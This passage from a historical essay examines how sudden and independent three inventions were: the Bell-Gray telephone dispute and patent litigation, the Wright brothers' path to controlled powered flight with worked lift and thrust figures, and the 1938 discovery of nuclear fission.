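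Hill's evidence was a version of the specification that lacked the passage. Bell had given this version to George Brown of Toronto for use in seeking a British patent. The majority of the court thought it was an earlier draft, since it was full of corrections and differed from the American application in more than thirty other places. They also cited a letter of May 4, 1875, to Bell's backer Gardiner Hubbard as proof that Bell had already thought about varying the resistance. Beauchamp's account is worse for Bell, because it says the passage was also missing from a copy that Bell had notarized shortly before he applied. If so, the court's view that Brown's version was an earlier draft would not be enough to explain the omission.

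The rest of the accusation concerns Gray's drawing. In April 1886 Zenas Wilber, the examiner who had handled both filings, swore that he was an alcoholic and had owed money to Marcellus Bailey, one of Bell's lawyers. He said he had told Bailey about the caveat, shown Bell the drawing in Washington, and received $100 from Bell later that day. Bell swore that none of this had happened. Wilber had contradicted the story in an affidavit of October 1885, which he now said he had signed while drunk. Lawyers for the Pan-Electric Telephone Company, which was fighting Bell's patent, had drawn up the 1886 affidavit.

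The debt seems to have been real, since Beauchamp found it in documents filed in court. But even if Wilber's story is true, it does not explain the passage in the patent. Wilber said he told Bailey about the caveat only after suspending the application on February 19, and the court found that any changes to the text must have come before then. His story could explain why Bell tried a liquid transmitter the day after he came home. Bell admitted in an 1877 letter to Gray that he had known the caveat had something to do with a wire vibrating in water, and he testified in 1879 that he had discussed it with Wilber in a general way.

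Bell's defenders reply that examiners often asked applicants about points of conflict, and that Bell built the device described in his own patent, which had a wire dipping into the liquid, rather than Gray's device. They also point out that he had used cups of mercury in experiments since 1873. But a neighbor who watched some of those experiments wrote in 1874 that a tuning fork made and broke the circuit in the mercury. In that case the cup was only a switch, which weakens the argument.

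Benjamin Brown, a retired physicist, sided with Bell in a 2020 paper that Marquette University announced as the definitive end of the controversy. TheCollector's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal the World’s Most Famous Patent?* includes a letter from Bell's fiancée, Mabel, dated January 17, 1876, in the case for Bell. Evidence from before February 14 is the most useful because nobody at the patent office could yet have leaked Gray's caveat.

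It seems unlikely that anyone altered the patent, though conflicting accounts of the drafts leave some doubt. More plausibly, what Bell heard in Washington encouraged him to try water. That would have been improper, since Gray's caveat was confidential, but it would not make Gray the source of Bell's main idea, which Bell had tried out with induction the previous June.

### The Supreme Court's decision

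The Supreme Court never ruled on Gray's claim to have been first. Western Union had acquired the claim and used it in its defense when Bell's company sued in 1878. A year later Western Union settled, leaving the telephone business and giving up the claims of Gray, Thomas Edison and the physicist Amos Dolbear to have preceded Bell. Lemley writes that the conflict between Bell's and Gray's filings went to the Supreme Court, but Gray mattered there mainly because of the alleged theft.

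The court ruled for Bell on March 19, 1888, by four votes to three. His opponents argued that he had nothing to patent because he had not yet sent intelligible speech when he applied. Chief Justice Morrison Waite accepted that fact but held that an inventor could patent a process before perfecting it, as long as he described it clearly enough for a skilled person to understand and pointed out "some practicable way of putting it into operation". Other people had since built instruments exactly as the patent directed, and these had carried speech. Waite added that one success was enough, no matter how many others failed.

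Waite also held that the patent covered the process of sending speech by varying a continuous current, whatever the apparatus. He wrote that "to follow Reis is to fail, but to follow Bell is to succeed." Reis had known what the vibrations had to do but had tried to produce them by switching the current on and off.

The three dissenters based their opinion on another claimant, Daniel Drawbaugh, a mechanic from Eberly's Mills, Pennsylvania. They were satisfied that he had sent speech over a wire by 1869 and cited more than seventy witnesses. The majority had better reasons for doubting him. In 1882 Drawbaugh's side tested reproductions of his early instruments for three days, and the instruments carried an occasional word but no sentences. He had also kept quiet for four years after Bell became famous. When a telegraph operator toured his shop in 1881, Drawbaugh forgot to show him the telephone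 and mentioned it only as the visitor was getting back into his carriage.

We can therefore learn little about Bell and Gray from the close vote, but the litigation helps explain why people remember the telephone as a sudden invention. American courts gave broad patents to pioneers and narrow ones to people who had improved something step by step, so Bell's lawyers had every reason to present his work as a sharp break with the past, and their opponents to present it as gradual. Grosvenor Lowrey, arguing against Bell, summarized for the justices what physicists already knew in 1861. Beauchamp argues that the idea of the telephone as one man's single invention was a bold legal claim that later became common knowledge.

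The money at stake also attracted more rival claimants. When Bell's company sued one firm, the firm named fifteen people who had supposedly invented the telephone before Bell, and *Scientific American* called the number of claimants "a faithful index of the value of the prize". Counting every claimant would greatly overstate how many people had independently invented the telephone.

### From a talking wire to a telephone service

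In an induction telephone, the speaker's voice supplies all the energy of the signal, so the sound at the far end is faint. A carbon transmitter draws power from a battery instead. The voice presses on a piece of carbon, which improves the electrical contact and lets more of the battery's current through. The voice only has to control the current, so the signal can carry more energy than the voice.

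The carbon transmitter was another near-simultaneous invention. According to the Telecommunications History Group, Edison applied for a patent on April 27, 1877, two weeks after Emile Berliner had filed a caveat for his own transmitter, and their dispute lasted until 1886. In London, David Hughes showed in 1878 that loose contacts between pieces of carbon could pick up very faint sounds. He called his device a microphone and did not patent it. Francis Blake developed the transmitter that Bell's company adopted. Telephones used carbon transmitters into the 1970s.

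These transmitters worked by varying resistance, as Gray's caveat and the disputed passage in Bell's patent had proposed. Invention & Technology is right that the liquid transmitter did not lead directly to the first commercial telephones, which used induction. But variable resistance became essential within two years. The disputed passage matters because the courts held that Bell's patent covered this method too, which was part of why the patent was so valuable.

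Other people improved the receiver. Goodman (2014), in *Party Line*, describes how Eli Whitney Blake and John Peirce of Brown University, who had been working on a telephone at about the same time as Bell, finished one in 1877. Its receiver had a straight magnet and was much lighter than Bell's ten-pound receiver, which had a horseshoe magnet. Bell soon adopted the straight magnet.

A useful service also needed exchanges. Connecting every pair of n customers directly takes n(n − 1)/2 lines, but if an operator connects the calls, each customer needs only one. The first commercial exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, in January 1878 with 21 customers, who would otherwise have needed 210 lines. By October 1880, Bell's company counted exchanges in more than 275 towns and cities and over 100,000 telephones in use.

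### How strong a multiple the telephone is

The telephone clearly built on accumulated work. It is harder to say whether it improved smoothly, because nobody measured how much of a spoken message listeners could understand. The consonants Reis transmitted, Bell's muffled sounds of 1875 and the clear sentence of March 1876 suggest several steps instead of one. The last step may have seemed larger than it was because of a threshold effect, in which results change suddenly when a smoothly changing quantity crosses a critical value. Listeners who catch a third of the sounds may understand nothing, but once they catch most of them they can guess the rest.

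Whether Bell and Gray made the same invention depends on what counts as the telephone. If it means a plan for sending speech by continuously varying a current, there is a good case for multiple discovery, even if the worst accusations against Bell are true. Bell had arrived at such a plan using electromagnetic induction by June 1875, and Gray had arrived at one using variable resistance by February 1876. Bell suspected Gray of spying on him, but I know of no good evidence that Gray did.

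Bell's independence is doubtful if the telephone is defined as a liquid transmitter, because he knew something about Gray's caveat before he built his own. But if it is defined as an instrument that carried intelligible speech, Bell had one in March 1876, when Gray had only a drawing. Gray had described the idea in his caveat and had the skill to build it, so somebody would probably have built a working telephone without Bell. It might not have happened very soon, though, because Gray thought the telegraph mattered more and put the idea aside.

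## Powered flight: a century of work before 1903 and the decade after

An airplane needs wings that can carry its weight, an engine and propeller that can overcome air resistance, and controls that let a pilot keep it balanced. By 1900 experimenters had made progress on each of these, but nobody had combined them in a machine that could carry a person. Wilbur and Orville Wright, who ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, did so on December 17, 1903, near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. They recorded weights, wind speeds, distances and times, so we can check how close their machine came to failing and how quickly flying improved afterward.

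### What the precursors supplied

In 1799 George Cayley, a young Englishman, sketched a machine with a curved fixed wing and a tail that had vertical and horizontal surfaces. A bird's flapping wings provide both lift and thrust. Cayley separated the two, so that fixed wings would hold the machine up and something else would push it forward. Culick (2003), in *The Wright Brothers*, calls this revolutionary and says that Cayley's ideas dominated attempts to build aircraft in the nineteenth century. In France, Alphonse Pénaud used Cayley's layout for a small model powered by twisted rubber, and explained how a horizontal tail keeps such a machine level.

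Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, measured the lift of curved wings and published his results in 1889. He then built gliders and kept his balance by swinging his body as he hung beneath them. His longest glides covered about 820 feet. The Wrights estimated that he had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. He died in a crash in 1896, and the news revived the Wrights' childhood interest in flying.

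Other people concentrated on power. Hiram Maxim spent $100,000 on an 8,000-pound steam-powered machine. It lifted off the ground in the early 1890s, but its crew could not balance it. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unmanned steam-powered models more than half a mile in 1896. According to *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation*, he then received $50,000 from the War Department and $20,000 from the Smithsonian to build a piloted version. Its gasoline engine produced about 50 horsepower, four times as much as the Wrights', but the pilot had no way to stop the aircraft from rolling to one side. Langley's team launched it from a houseboat on the Potomac in October and December 1903. It fell into the river both times, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew.

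Small gasoline engines were also becoming available. In late 1902 a manufacturer offered the Wrights a 135-pound engine that supposedly produced 8 horsepower. Newcomen's first steam engine had produced less power than that and needed its own building.

### An open exchange of designs

Octave Chanute, a civil engineer in Chicago, introduced many of these people to each other's work. His book *Progress in Flying Machines* (1894) surveyed what experimenters had tried. His own glider had two wings, one above the other, braced with a truss borrowed from bridges, and the Wrights adapted this design. Chanute also gave them an instrument for measuring angles, lent them an assistant and exchanged long technical letters with Wilbur. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1901), Wilbur thanks him for sending one of Lilienthal's plates of data.

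Meyer (2013), in *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention*, compares this exchange to open-source software. Experimenters shared their results in journals, clubs, letters and visits, and treated the hundreds of aeronautical patents before 1900 more like publications than property. Lawrence Hargrave, who developed the box kite in Australia, and Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian who flew in Paris, refused on principle to patent their aircraft. Meyer argues that experimenters shared their work because they cared more about solving the problem than about starting a business, which few of them expected to do.

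*Aeronautics patentees and their strategies, 1880-1918* (Meyer, 2025) uses information on about 14,000 patents. Until 1905, aeronautical patents grew by 5% to 7% a year, about as fast as patents in general, so no one could have predicted a breakthrough from the totals. Before 1900, more than half of aeronautical patents were for balloons and other lighter-than-air craft, but the share for fixed-wing designs grew from under 20% in the 1880s to more than half after 1908. That share rose fastest between 1903 and 1905, before most people had heard of the Wrights' success.

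The Wrights benefited from the exchange and at first contributed to it. Wilbur published two articles in July 1901 and lectured to engineers in Chicago that September. After their 1902 glider worked, they became more guarded. When Langley heard about the glider and tried to meet them, they politely put him off.

### Control before power

In his Chicago lecture, Wilbur said that people already knew how to build adequate wings and engines but still had to work out how to balance and steer. A pilot has to control three kinds of rotation: pitch, in which the nose moves up or down; roll, in which one wing rises and the other drops; and yaw, in which the nose swings left or right.

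Most designers wanted a machine that would right itself. The Wrights thought such designs worked in calm air but made the effect of gusts worse, so they left the balancing to the pilot. They also rejected Lilienthal's method of balancing by shifting his weight. A pilot weighs the same however large the wings are, but the force of a gust grows with the area of the wings, so the method could not work for large machines.

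In August 1899 Wilbur flew a five-foot kite whose wings he could twist with cords. The side that met the air at a steeper angle gained lift, and the kite rolled. A movable horizontal surface controlled pitch. Twisting the wings, a method called wing warping, used the force of the air to restore balance and could work at any size. It was the most original part of the airplane, but it was also a multiple discovery. John Montgomery, an American glider builder, had tried it earlier in the 1890s, though few people knew about it. Culick is convinced that the Wrights came up with it independently, because Wilbur's method depended on having two wings, one above the other, and Montgomery's gliders had only one.

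The Wrights took their first full-size glider to Kitty Hawk in 1900 because the winds there were strong and steady. They had hoped for hours of practice but managed about two minutes of free gliding. The controls worked well, but the wings produced too little lift. In 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, to about 300 square feet, but got only about a third of the lift they had calculated.

Wilbur also found that the glider sometimes turned the wrong way. Twisting a wing to a steeper angle increases its drag as well as its lift, so the rising wing falls behind and pulls the nose away from the turn. He went home so discouraged that he said people would not fly for fifty years.

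In 1902 the Wrights added a fixed vertical tail, which helped in some turns and made others more dangerous. Orville suggested making it movable, and Wilbur connected it to the warping control so that the pilot could work both with one motion. The pilot could now control the glider in all three axes, which Culick considers the brothers' greatest technical achievement. They made nearly a thousand glides that September and October, some longer than 600 feet.

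### The wind tunnel

Wilbur gave several reasons for the poor lift of 1901. The wind gauge read almost 15% too high, which exaggerated the expected lift by about a third, because lift depends on the square of the speed. The standard figure for air pressure was also too high. Lilienthal's value for the lift of a curved wing at a small angle was nearly 50% higher than the Wrights' own measurements, and placing one wing above another cost some lift. With the air-pressure figure that Wilbur soon adopted, which was two-thirds of the old one, the first three errors would leave

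$$\frac{1}{1.15^2} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 0.34$$

of the calculated lift, almost exactly the third that he observed. No single mistake had to be very large.

Late in 1901 the brothers built a wooden wind tunnel to make their own measurements. Frank Wenham had invented the wind tunnel thirty years earlier, but the brothers' balance for measuring lift was ingenious. Engler explains in *The Story of the Wright Brothers Wind Tunnel* that the lift of a miniature wing pulled a set of arms to one side, while the wind pushing on flat strips with the same total area pulled them back. Once the brothers had removed the effect of the wing's drag, the sine of the angle at which the arms settled equaled the lift coefficient, which is the wing's lift as a share of the force on a flat plate facing the wind. An angle of 30° meant a coefficient of 0.5. The wind speed and the disputed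 air-pressure figure canceled out.

The Wrights measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0° to 45°, in steps of 2.5°. Engler says they were also the first to check laboratory results against flights. They concluded that Lilienthal's data were good after all. NASA explains that his figures were right for his short wings with curved outlines but not for the Wrights' long rectangular ones. Culick attributes more of the discrepancy to the air-pressure constant. Wilbur's estimates suggest that both mattered.

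### Checking the lift of the 1903 Flyer

The lift equation of the time was

$$L = k\,V^2 A\,C_L$$

where L is the lift in pounds, V is the speed through the air in miles per hour, A is the wing area in square feet and C_L is the lift coefficient. The constant k is the force of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a square foot of flat plate. Its usual value was 0.005. People called it Smeaton's coefficient, after the same John Smeaton who tested Newcomen engines, although the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission notes that others had worked it out from data in his paper.

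Wilbur settled on 0.0033. This was not a new discovery. In an October 1901 letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, he pointed out that Langley had found values of about two-thirds of Smeaton's, and that the Weather Bureau and another experimenter, Dines, had found about the same. NASA gets nearly the same result from modern measurements of air density and the drag of a flat plate:

$$k = 1.28 \times \tfrac12 \times 0.00237 \times \left(\tfrac{88}{60}\right)^2 \approx 0.0033$$

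The Wrights' 1903 machine, known as the Flyer, had 510 square feet of wing. At 30 miles an hour and with a lift coefficient of 0.5, its lift was

$$0.0033 \times 30^2 \times 510 \times 0.5 \approx 757 \text{ pounds}$$

Bookworks' *1903 Wright Flyer* (2014), a specification sheet, gives the weight as 605 pounds without a pilot and 750 pounds with an average pilot of 145 pounds. The old constant would have predicted a lift of 1,148 pounds, about 50 percent more. A designer who trusted it would have thought 333 square feet of wing enough to lift 750 pounds, but a wing that size would have lifted only about 495 at that speed.

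The close agreement is partly luck. The wing area and weight are well known, but the airspeed is less certain. On its longest flight the Flyer covered 852 feet over the ground in 59 seconds, or about 10 miles an hour, into a wind of about 20. Orville's wind readings just before and after that flight ranged from about 18 to 22 miles an hour, which would put the lift between about 660 and 860 pounds.

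The lift coefficient of 0.5 is also a round number, and a pilot can change the coefficient by tilting the nose. In steady flight it takes whatever value makes lift equal weight, so a coefficient of 0.33 would have made the old constant fit just as well. The separate measurements of air pressure are therefore better evidence for 0.0033 than this calculation. The value of 0.5 is at least realistic. It corresponds to 0.64 on the modern scale, where coefficients are 1.28 times larger, and Culick uses 0.6 in his analysis of the Wrights' aircraft.

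### Propellers, an engine and just enough thrust

The Wrights had expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers but found only rules of thumb. They instead treated a propeller as a wing traveling in a spiral, which let them design it from their wind tunnel tables. After months of argument they built propellers that, by their calculation, turned 66% of the power they received into useful work, compared with about 50% for Maxim's and Langley's.

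The brothers doubted that the 135-pound motor really produced 8 horsepower, and other companies were too busy to build one for them. They designed their own, and Charles Taylor, their mechanic, did the machine work. Six weeks after starting the design, they had an engine running on the test block. The finished version gave 16 horsepower for a few seconds and then dropped to 12.

In Wright and Wright, *The Early History of the Airplane*, the brothers put the loss in the drive chains at 5%. The useful power was therefore about 12 × 0.95 × 0.66, or 7.5 horsepower. One horsepower is 550 foot-pounds a second, and 30 miles an hour is 44 feet a second, so

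$$\text{thrust} = \frac{7.5 \times 550}{44} \approx 94 \text{ pounds}$$

To keep 750 pounds in level flight with 94 pounds of thrust, the Flyer had to produce about eight times as much lift as drag. The 1900 glider had a ratio of about six. With propellers like Maxim's or Langley's, the Flyer would have had only about 71 pounds of thrust and needed a ratio of more than ten. A modest shortfall in either the wings or the propellers could therefore have kept it on the ground.

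### The four flights

The Flyer ran along a 60-foot rail into a wind of more than 20 miles an hour, so it needed very little ground speed to take off. Orville flew first, covering 120 feet over the ground in 12 seconds, or about 540 feet through the air counting the headwind. The next two flights were slightly longer. At noon Wilbur flew 852 feet in 59 seconds, fairly steadily in the middle but with sharp dips at the start and end. A gust then rolled the empty machine over and ended that year's flying.

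Orville Wright carefully defined what he and Wilbur had been the first to do. Their machine had raised a man into the air by its own power, flown forward without losing speed, and landed at a point as high as its starting point. The last two conditions rule out a glide and a leap from a ramp. They also show that the achievement depended on crossing a threshold of thrust. Below it a machine can only descend or slow down, but just above it the machine can keep flying.

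The flights were hardly an advance in distance or time in the air. Wilbur's best was about 30 feet longer than Lilienthal's longest glides, and earlier that autumn the brothers had soared against the wind in their glider for more than a minute.

### Learning to turn

In 1904 the Wrights moved to a pasture near Dayton, where the wind was lighter. Their new machine had a more powerful engine but often failed to take off, so they built a catapult that used a falling weight to pull it along the rail. On September 20 Wilbur flew the first full circle.

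The Wrights' machine would not straighten out of some turns, and several flights ended in crashes. Wilbur found the cause in September 1905. In a turn, the wings must hold up the weight and also pull the machine around the curve. At a 30° bank, they must produce about 15% more lift than in level flight. With little power to spare, the machine slowed down, and the inner wing, already the slower of the two, lost its lift. The pilot could prevent this by pointing the nose down slightly to pick up speed. On October 5, Wilbur flew about 24 miles in 39 minutes, circling the field until his fuel ran out. By then the brothers had spent only about twelve hours in the air between them, including all their gliding.

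The Wrights made a lasting mistake by putting the surface that controlled pitch in front of the wings, partly because they blamed Lilienthal's tail for his death. This placement, together with the positions of the engine and pilot, made the Flyer very unstable. Culick and his colleagues calculated that an error in pitch would double in about half a second, roughly as fast as a person can react. The Wrights added a horizontal tail behind the wings in 1910 and removed the front surface within a year. This gave them the layout Cayley sketched in 1799, combined with their own control system.

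### From Santos-Dumont to Blériot

After October 1905 the brothers stopped flying for two and a half years while they tried to sell their machine. Santos-Dumont flew 722 feet in Paris in November 1906 before official observers. Henri Farman flew a one-kilometer circuit in January 1908. Wilbur's public flights in France began that August and showed European pilots that an airplane could be controlled much better than theirs. Alford (1908), in *The Wright Aeroplane*, reported flights of over an hour, heights of 300 feet and speeds above 40 miles an hour. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in July 1909.

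| Date | Pilot | Time in the air | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 17, 1903 | Wilbur Wright | 59 seconds | 852 feet |
| November 9, 1904 | Wilbur Wright | 5 minutes | 2.75 miles |
| October 5, 1905 | Wilbur Wright | 39 minutes | 24 miles |
| November 12, 1906 | Santos-Dumont | 21 seconds | 722 feet |
| January 13, 1908 | Farman | 1 minute 28 seconds | 1 kilometer circuit |
| December 31, 1908 | Wilbur Wright | 2 hours 20 minutes | 77 miles |
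| July 25, 1909 | Blériot | 37 minutes | about 23 miles |
| July 1914 | Reinhold Böhm | 24 hours 12 minutes | – |

The longest time in the air rose about fortyfold in the 22 months after the first flight, doubling roughly every four months. It took nearly nine more years to rise by a similar factor. Progress was fastest just after the first flight, when the Wright brothers had a machine they could practice on and obvious faults to fix.

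The airplane took even longer to become useful. The Flyer of 1903 carried one person, needed a strong wind to take off and lasted one morning. AI Impacts has noticed the same pattern in many technologies, whose first versions almost always have very little practical value. By 1908 the Wrights had a contract to supply the U.S. Army with a machine that could carry two men at 40 miles an hour, with enough fuel for 125 miles. But Meyer reports that in about 1911 passenger traffic was minimal and military and postal contracts were small. The industry didn't earn substantial revenue until the First World War, and nobody flew across the Atlantic nonstop until 1919.

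The first powered flight can therefore be dated, but flying became useful over a decade or more. Most people in 1904 saw no difference between airplanes and airships. About a dozen reporters watched the Wrights' first trial that year, when the machine slid off the end of its rail. When the reporters later heard about flights lasting several minutes, they were not very interested, because they knew that airships had stayed up longer.

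### Rival claims to be first

Whether anyone flew before the Wrights depends on what counts as flying. Clément Ader's steam-powered machine hopped about 160 feet in France in 1890, and Maxim's also left the ground, but neither flew under control. Ingenium's *Sorry, but no, the Wright brothers did not really invent the airplane*, a four-part survey from a group of Canadian museums, covers piloted, powered machines built or tested before December 17, 1903. Some were far from practical, such as the two-seater with flapping wings that William Horgan, a mason, completed in Chicago. The survey is good evidence that many people were trying to fly, but it includes machines nobody flew, so it can't show that several people succeeded.

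Supporters of Gustave Whitehead say he flew in Connecticut in 1901, but no photograph of him in powered flight has turned up and most historians reject the claim. Richard Pearse built a powered machine in New Zealand at about the same time as the Wrights and may have made short hops. He later credited the Wrights with the first successful powered flights.

Many Brazilians regard Santos-Dumont as the inventor of the airplane because he took off on wheels, in public, without a rail or catapult. The Wrights did not use a catapult until 1904, so it is a poor argument against their 1903 flights, though those flights did rely on a strong wind. But by the time Santos-Dumont flew 722 feet in a straight line, Wilbur Wright had already flown 24 miles in circles.

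### How much later without the Wrights

Culick is certain that somebody else would have invented the airplane in the early years of the twentieth century. Other aviators' later flights give some idea of how long the delay would have been. Santos-Dumont made his first sustained flight almost three years after the Wrights made theirs, and Farman flew his circuit a little over three years after Wilbur's first circle. Nobody else flew as far as Wilbur had in 1905 until the autumn of 1908.

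These gaps probably understate the delay, because the Europeans did not work independently. Ferdinand Ferber, a French army officer, read about the Wrights' gliders, built crude copies from 1902 and revived French interest in airplanes. Culick traces Blériot's involvement to that revival. By 1908 Blériot had nearly everything he needed for a practical airplane except three-axis control, which he learned from the Wrights. The shift toward fixed-wing patents between 1903 and 1905 suggests that other inventors were already going in the right direction, but Meyer thinks they were responding to news, some of which may have been about the Wrights' gliders.

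Without the Wrights, someone else would probably have flown a powered machine in a straight line by about 1910. A machine that could turn safely might have taken several years longer, because few other people were working on control. Many people worked toward powered flight, but only the Wrights are known to have achieved controlled flight independently, so it is a weaker example of multiple discovery than calculus, which Leibniz worked out without Newton's help.

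### The patent suits

The Wrights applied for a patent in 1903 and received it in 1906. It covered their system for controlling roll and yaw, not the airplane as a whole. WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation* reports that Chanute was dismayed because he thought the brothers had learned from an open community and then refused to share with it. Culick finds no evidence that Chanute contributed anything technical except the truss, so the WIPO article's claim that the brothers relied on his airplane design is too strong.

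From 1909 the brothers sued other fliers and manufacturers, above all the American builder Glenn Curtiss, who controlled roll with small movable surfaces called ailerons instead of twisting the wings. American courts held that the patent covered ailerons too. According to Meyer, the Wrights won in the United States but not in other countries. The lawsuits ended in 1917, when the wartime government pressed American manufacturers to pool their patents.

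Lemley writes that the Wrights' lawsuits delayed better planes from Curtiss and others for over a decade. That cannot be right, since only eight years passed between the first suits and the patent pool, and Curtiss kept building and selling airplanes during that time. A smaller delay in the United States is plausible, because the threat of royalties and injunctions must have put off some investors, and American aviation had fallen behind Europe's by 1914.

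Meyer has not yet found a clear effect of the American patent suits on aeronautical patenting. Patent applications in the field more than quadrupled between 1907 and 1910 and then fell, with similar trends in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. If the suits had been the main cause of the fall, it would probably have been much steeper in the United States. Meyer suggests other reasons, including the lack of revenue and the arrival of standard designs, which left less room for new ones. He also notes that the suits could in principle have encouraged inventors as easily as discouraged them.

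## Nuclear fission: the discovery, the first reactor and the bomb

Nuclear fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus into two lighter ones of comparable size. It releases a great deal of energy and a few neutrons, which can split more nuclei and sustain a chain reaction. Two chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938, physicists in Chicago ran the first reactor in December 1942, and the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945.

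The discovery, the first reactor and the bomb are often remembered as one breakthrough, but each was sudden in a different way. The discovery surprised almost everybody, including the people who made it. The reactor started at a sharp threshold, which its builders had expected. The bomb was a leap in measured performance. The first atomic bombs were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than any earlier explosive, whereas the Wright Flyer's longest flight was only slightly better than a good glide.

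### Forty years of talk about atomic energy

The hope of using atomic energy was much older than the discovery of fission. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, trace it to the discovery of radioactivity in 1896. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as "a storehouse stuffed with explosives", possibly waiting only for a detonator. By 1914 H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel. The difficulty, as Soddy had also seen, was that the breakup of one radioactive atom did not set off the next. In 1932 physicists at Cambridge split light nuclei by firing protons at them, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the reactions released. Ernest Rutherford, who ran the laboratory, said the next year that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means then available was "talking moonshine".

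James Chadwick, also at Cambridge, identified the neutron in 1932. A neutron has no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel it and even a slow one can enter. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, realized in 1933–34 that if each neutron made a nucleus release more than one new neutron, the reaction would spread by itself. He had beryllium in mind, which soon proved unsuitable (Esposito and Pisanti, 2008, *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile*). Herbert Anderson, who later worked on the first reactor, thought that Szilard had the idea partly because he had read Wells. Szilard had the principle of the chain reaction about five years before anyone knew of a reaction that could sustain one.

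### Four years of near misses

In 1934 Enrico Fermi and his group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. A heavy nucleus usually absorbed a neutron, and then one of its neutrons turned into a proton, which moved it one place up the periodic table. Uranium, element 92, was the heaviest element known, so the group hoped to make element 93. They found several new kinds of radioactivity in the bombarded uranium. Fermi ruled out the elements just below uranium as the source and concluded that he had made something heavier, but much of the radioactivity came from fragments of split uranium.

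The German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost immediately that Fermi had not ruled out uranium breaking into several large pieces, but she did not test the idea. Segrè, who had worked with Fermi in Rome, recalls in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* that the groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew her article. He thought that any of them could easily have discovered fission in 1935 if they had grasped the article's importance.

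Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, reports Segrè's suggestion that Ida Noddack's reputation counted against her because she and her husband had wrongly claimed to have discovered element 43. That element, now called technetium, is a fission product, and Fermi's group had mistaken it for element 93.

Researchers repeatedly missed other evidence of fission. Fermi's group put uranium in front of a detector that would have registered the huge electrical pulses from fission fragments, but the aluminum foil they had wrapped around the uranium to block its ordinary radiation also stopped the fragments. Gottfried von Droste made the same mistake in Berlin. A group in Zurich apparently saw the pulses and blamed a faulty detector. In 1936 Fritz Strassmann, a chemist in Berlin, thought he had found barium in bombarded uranium. Barium is element 56, far too light to come from uranium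 by any known process, and his colleague Lise Meitner, a physicist, told him to throw the result away. By July 1938 Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch in Paris had found a substance that behaved almost exactly like lanthanum, element 57. They thought they could partly separate it from lanthanum, probably because their sample was a mixture.

The physicists had a good theoretical reason for ignoring these signs. George Gamow had explained in 1928 how a nucleus emits an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. The particle has to get through an electrical barrier, and a fragment's chance of getting through falls steeply as its charge rises. Pearson notes that, by this theory, uranium struck by a slow neutron would be 10⁴⁵³ times less likely to split in half than to eject an alpha particle. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, adds that chemists also made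 a false assumption. They expected elements beyond uranium to resemble metals such as rhenium, and some fission products do, so the evidence seemed to support the mistake.

### Barium and the liquid drop

By 1938 Strassmann, Meitner and the chemist Otto Hahn had to invent ever stranger decay chains to explain their results. Meitner, who was of Jewish descent, fled Germany that July. Hahn doubted the Paris group's chemistry and set out with Strassmann to check it. They found what looked like radium, element 88, but could not separate it from the barium they had added to carry it out of solution, because it was itself barium. In their paper, submitted on December 22, they wrote that as "nuclear chemists" they could not yet bring themselves to take "such a drastic step".

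Hahn had written to Meitner, who discussed the result with her nephew, the physicist Otto Frisch, on a walk in the Swedish snow. In *The Discovery of Fission*, written with Wheeler, Frisch recalls how he and Meitner came to picture the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, but the repulsion between its protons works against it. Frisch estimated that the two effects would cancel at about element 100. Uranium is close to that limit, so a neutron could set the drop wobbling until it stretched and divided. Gamow's calculation did not apply, because no ready-made fragment had to break through the barrier.

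Meitner worked out the energy from the masses of the nuclei. In modern figures, it takes about 7.6 million electron volts (MeV) to remove an average particle from a uranium nucleus and about 8.5 MeV to remove one from a nucleus half that size. The 236 particles in uranium-235 plus a neutron therefore release about

$$236 \times (8.5 - 7.6) \approx 210 \text{ MeV}$$

Frisch and Meitner separately estimated that the two fragments would repel each other with about 200 MeV. When Frisch told Niels Bohr, Bohr struck his forehead and said that they had all been idiots. The explanation took a few days, but it rested on a decade of theory. Stuewer shows in *The Meitner-Frisch Interpretation of Nuclear Fission* that Gamow had invented the liquid-drop model exactly ten years earlier. In 1936, Bohr had added the idea that a captured neutron shares its energy with the whole nucleus.

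### Whether fission was a multiple discovery

Only Hahn and Strassmann identified the barium, so on a strict count the discovery is a singleton. Without them, someone else would probably have made it soon. Segrè thought that Curie and Savitch would likely have discovered fission if they had recognized their lanthanum. Hahn and Strassmann were partly checking Curie and Savitch's Paris results when they made their discovery, so the two efforts weren't fully independent.

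Several capable groups were working on the problem, but this helped less than one might expect because they all assumed that uranium could not split. *A brief history of the "Delayed" discovery of nuclear fission* calls the delay abnormally long for a period when discoveries in nuclear physics seemed to come almost daily. This case is an exception to Lemley's point that inventors who share the same published knowledge tend to find the same solutions, and it shows that they can also miss the same one.

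Progress was very fast after the news came out. Frisch detected the fragments in January 1939, and many others did so at almost the same time. *Nuclear Fission*, a survey from the end of that year, describes a "deluge" of papers before the end of February, from Copenhagen to Berkeley. These were confirmations more than independent discoveries, since everybody now knew what to look for.

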